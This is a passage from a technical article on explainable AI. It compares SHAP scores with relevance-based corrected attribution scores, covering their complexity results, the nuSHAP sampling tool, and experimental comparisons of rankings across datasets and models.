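Arenas and colleagues also studied formulas that are an OR of ANDs without negation, such as (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3). If widely believed assumptions hold, no efficient algorithm can approximate the SHAP scores of all such formulas to within a small relative error, or even decide which of two features has the smaller score.

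Relevance can be easy to compute for the same formulas. At the instance where every feature is 1, the AXps are the AND terms that contain no smaller term, so the relevant features are the ones in those terms. Neither SHAP scores nor relevance is harder to compute for every kind of model.

### Why corrected scores are hard on these circuits

On a d-DNNF circuit, it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient, because this only requires comparing its average output with the predicted class. Deciding relevance is harder because it may require searching exponentially many sets. Huang, Marques-Silva and three co-authors showed in 2023 that deciding relevance on these circuits is NP-complete.

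Because of this result, Huang and Marques-Silva expressed doubt in the *Inadequacy* paper about repairing the scores. An algorithm that gives 0 to every irrelevant feature and to no others also decides relevance, so it can't run in polynomial time on these circuits unless P = NP.

The argument covers every score that respects relevance, including the indices that count AXps. It doesn't rule out good approximations, because an estimate can be very close to a small score without showing whether that score is exactly 0.

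It also doesn't apply to decision trees, where deciding relevance takes polynomial time. Each leaf with a different prediction gives a set of features whose values on the path to that leaf conflict with the instance. The minimal sets are the CXps. The selector function's tree has two leaves with output 0, reached by x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and by x1 = 0, x3 = 0. These paths conflict with the instance (1,1,1) on {2} and {1,3}, so those sets are its CXps. For Boolean trees, the earlier score that divides credit equally within each CXp is therefore also easy to compute.

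Corrected scores can be hard to compute even when it is trivial to check whether a set of features is sufficient. For example, a classifier might give each feature a positive weight and output 1 when the weights of the features with value 1 add up to at least a fixed quota. At the instance where every feature is 1, a set is sufficient if its total weight reaches the quota, so the sufficiency game is a weighted voting game. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* cites a 1994 proof that computing Shapley values in such games is #P-complete, although faster methods exist when the weights are small whole numbers. According to the same overview, nobody has yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for exact corrected scores.

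### Other models and other games

Most earlier complexity results concerned the conditional game. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extended them to the interventional and baseline games. It considered independent features, empirical distributions (given by a finite dataset) and hidden Markov models, which generate correlated features through a chain of unobserved states.

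| Model | Interventional and baseline games | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees, linear regression, tree ensembles for regression | Polynomial for all three distributions | Polynomial for independent features, hard for the other two |
| Tree ensembles for classification | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

"Hard" here means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP. Some of these results hold even for uniformly distributed inputs, so the expected-value game can also be hard to compute, and its computational advantage is limited to certain models.

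Additivity helps explain the difference between the two kinds of tree ensemble. It lets an algorithm score each tree of a regression ensemble separately and combine the results. This shortcut fails for ensembles that take a majority vote, because a majority vote is not a sum. It also fails for corrected scores, which are not additive across models.

### Estimating corrected scores by sampling

In the *Rekindled* paper, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé introduce nuSHAP, a prototype tool that estimates corrected scores. It draws random orders of the features, using a sampling method that Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009. A feature's estimated score is the share of these orders in which it completes the guarantee.

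The user chooses a maximum error ε and a small probability α. The method samples enough orders for each estimate to be within ε of the exact score with probability at least 1 − α. The experiments used ε = 0.0015 and α = 0.015. These values require at most about 660,000 orders under the usual normal approximation.

An irrelevant feature never completes a guarantee, so its estimate is exactly 0 however few orders the tool samples, and I1 cannot occur. A relevant feature can also get an estimate of 0 if it completes no guarantee in the sampled orders, so sampling can reproduce I3.

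All this assumes that the tool can check whether a set is sufficient, which may take a logic solver a long time for a neural network. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) report an average of 491 seconds to find one AXp for a network with 784 inputs and 32 hidden neurons. With another logical encoding of the same network, the search took 10.7 hours.

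At that speed, computing corrected scores for a single prediction from 660,000 feature orders would take roughly seven weeks. Finding an AXp by removing features one at a time takes 784 checks, so each check takes about 0.6 seconds. A binary search can find the feature that completes the guarantee in an order with about ten checks, or about six seconds per order.

### What a data sample leaves out

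For large models, nuSHAP therefore checks sufficiency only on a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches the instance on those features has the same prediction as the instance. This check takes time proportional to the number of features times the number of sampled inputs, and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé call the resulting explanations "data-accurate, but not model-accurate". A set that passes might not guarantee the prediction, because the sample may lack the input that would disprove it. The scores then agree with relevance on the sample, but not necessarily for the model.

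The selector function at (1,0,1) shows that even one input missing from the sample can matter. The table gives the corrected scores when the sample contains all eight inputs and when it lacks one.

| Sample | AXps on the sample | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight inputs | {1,2} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Without (1,1,1) | {1,2}, {1,3} | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Without (0,0,1) | {2} | 0 | 1 | 0 |

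Leaving one input out of the sample can bring back either of the selector function's original failures. If (1,1,1) is missing, fixing x1 and x3 appears to determine the prediction, so feature 3 gets the same score as feature 2 even though feature 3 is irrelevant for the model. If (0,0,1) is missing, feature 1 gets a score of 0 even though it is relevant.

Drawing more orders can't correct this, because the error ε measures only the distance from the exact score on the sample. The *Rekindled* claim that nuSHAP "is guaranteed not to mislead" therefore holds for the model only if the sample includes the inputs that determine which features are relevant.

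### Errors of definition and errors of estimation

A score from the SHAP tool can disagree with relevance because the exact score itself disagrees, which is an error of definition by the critics' standard, or because the tool estimates the exact score inaccurately. More computation can reduce only the estimation error.

In the *Inadequacy* paper, Huang and Marques-Silva tested the SHAP tool for estimation errors. They used the six circuits from their earlier experiment and gave the tool uniformly sampled inputs, so that it made the same assumption about the data as the exact calculation. The tool never reproduced the exact scores, so they compared the rankings by counting the pairs of features that the tool put in the wrong order.

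| Dataset | Instances | Pairs of features | Rankings without errors | Rankings with at most 4 wrong pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corral | 64 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| mux6 | 64 | 15 | 50 | 64 |
| 3of9 | 512 | 36 | 63 | 452 |
| xd6 | 512 | 36 | 0 | 64 |
| mof3710 | 1,024 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| par5+5 | 1,024 | 45 | 0 | 301 |
| Total | 3,200 | | 113 (3.53%) | 941 (29.41%) |

The 3.53% figure counts only rankings with every pair in the right order. About 95% of rankings had at most 12 wrong pairs, while a random order would get about 18 wrong on average with nine features, or 22 with ten. The tool's rankings were unreliable but much better than chance.

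Ties may account for some of the errors. When the exact scores of two features are equal, even a tiny estimation error puts one above the other. The paper does not specify how such pairs were treated.

These errors are not evidence against Shapley values themselves, which a program could compute exactly here by evaluating all 1,024 coalitions of the ten features. But the test does show that the tool's ranking may match neither the order given by relevance nor the one given by exact SHAP scores.

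### Pixels that the network ignores

Kar and colleagues report a different failure. They trained spiking neural networks, whose neurons send on-or-off pulses over time, to recognise handwritten digits in 784-pixel images. In some networks every connection has a weight of 0 or 1, and some pixels have a weight of 0 to every hidden neuron. These pixels can't affect the output, and Kar and colleagues prove that no AXp includes them.

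They ran the SHAP tool and treated a pixel as relevant if the absolute value of its score exceeded a fixed threshold. Many of the selected pixels had only zero-weight connections.

| Sample size | Mean computation time | Selected pixels with only zero-weight connections |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57.45% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46.34% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 36.95% |

This looks like an estimation error. In the interventional game, an ignored pixel is a null player, so its exact score is 0. In the conditional game, it could be nonzero, as in the earlier examples with correlated features. Marzouk and colleagues note that KernelSHAP, the tool's general-purpose estimator, typically computes interventional scores and has no formal guarantees. The share of wrongly selected pixels also fell as the sample grew, as one would expect from an estimation error.

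A method can treat the model as a black box and still give an ignored pixel exactly zero credit, so Kar and colleagues' explanation is too broad when it attributes the failure to SHAP's black-box approach. A method that samples orders can compare the output before and after it fixes a pixel, with all other pixels unchanged. If the network always gives the same output for the same input, the difference is exactly 0 for an ignored pixel. KernelSHAP instead fits a regression to a sample of coalitions, and the regression gives an ignored pixel some credit if that pixel happens to appear more often in coalitions with high worth.

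The result is therefore a serious warning about the tool, but it doesn't add to the Boolean counterexamples, which use exact scores.

### How nuSHAP's rankings compare with those of the SHAP tool

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* summarises an experiment that compared the SHAP tool with nuSHAP on 11 datasets. The models were logistic regression, decision trees, nearest-neighbour classifiers, boosted trees and a convolutional neural network. The critics tested 50 instances from each of the ten tabular datasets and 20 from MNIST, a set of handwritten-digit images. They recorded the inputs that the SHAP tool sampled and gave the same inputs to nuSHAP.

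They compared the top five features using rank-biased overlap. For each depth from one to five, this measure takes the share of features that the two lists have in common down to that depth, then adds the shares with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. First place matters most, so swapping the top two features in one of two identical lists lowers the result from 0.97 to 0.47.

The table shows the mean overlap when the SHAP scores are ranked by absolute value. The chance column, which is not from the overview, gives the expected overlap of two random rankings.

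| Dataset | Model | Features | Mean overlap | Chance | SHAP time (s) | nuSHAP time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | Logistic regression | 14 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 3.4 | 1.9 |
| corral | Logistic regression | 6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| iris | Decision tree | 4 | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| mux6 | Decision tree | 6 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| connect_4 | Nearest neighbours | 42 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 21.7 | 4.5 |
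| spambase | Nearest neighbours | 57 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| spectf | Nearest neighbours | 44 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| clean1 | Boosted trees | 166 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| coil2000 | Boosted trees | 85 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| dna | Boosted trees | 180 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 23.0 | 4.5 |
| MNIST | Neural network | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 281.3 | 48.9 |

The overlap between the two tools' results is above chance for every dataset except MNIST, and close to its maximum for iris. The critics' conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" fits MNIST, but weak agreement would describe most of the results more fairly.

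The overlap cannot reach 1, because the five weights add up to only 0.97, and for the four features of iris the limit is 0.94. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé also find it surprising that the overlap is never 1, but the highest values they report are 0.97 for mux6 and 0.94 for iris, so some of the rankings probably matched perfectly.

Ties can also lower the overlap. At (1,0,1), the selector function's corrected scores put features 1 and 2 in joint first place, while its SHAP scores rank the three features in the order 2, 1, 3. These rankings are compatible, but if nuSHAP lists feature 1 first, the overlap falls from 0.875 to 0.375.

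nuSHAP was faster on six of the 11 datasets, including the slowest ones. However, it started from inputs that the SHAP tool had already generated, so its times exclude the time spent generating them.

The tools differ in both the game and the estimator, so a low overlap alone isn't enough to identify the cause. The corral and mux6 results come closest to separating the two. For these, the SHAP tool used its exact method, which evaluates every coalition, and the samples contained nearly all 64 possible inputs. Estimation error should therefore be small, and the mean overlaps of 0.50 and 0.69 probably reflect mostly the difference between the games, along with the effect of ties. For MNIST, the SHAP tool relied on sampling and nuSHAP used only about 2,930 inputs per image, so the cause could be the games, the estimates or the incomplete sample.

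The experiment also counts any difference from nuSHAP's order as an error by the SHAP tool, even when both rank every relevant feature above every irrelevant one. A direct test of the original criticism would count how often the tool ranks an irrelevant feature above a relevant one.
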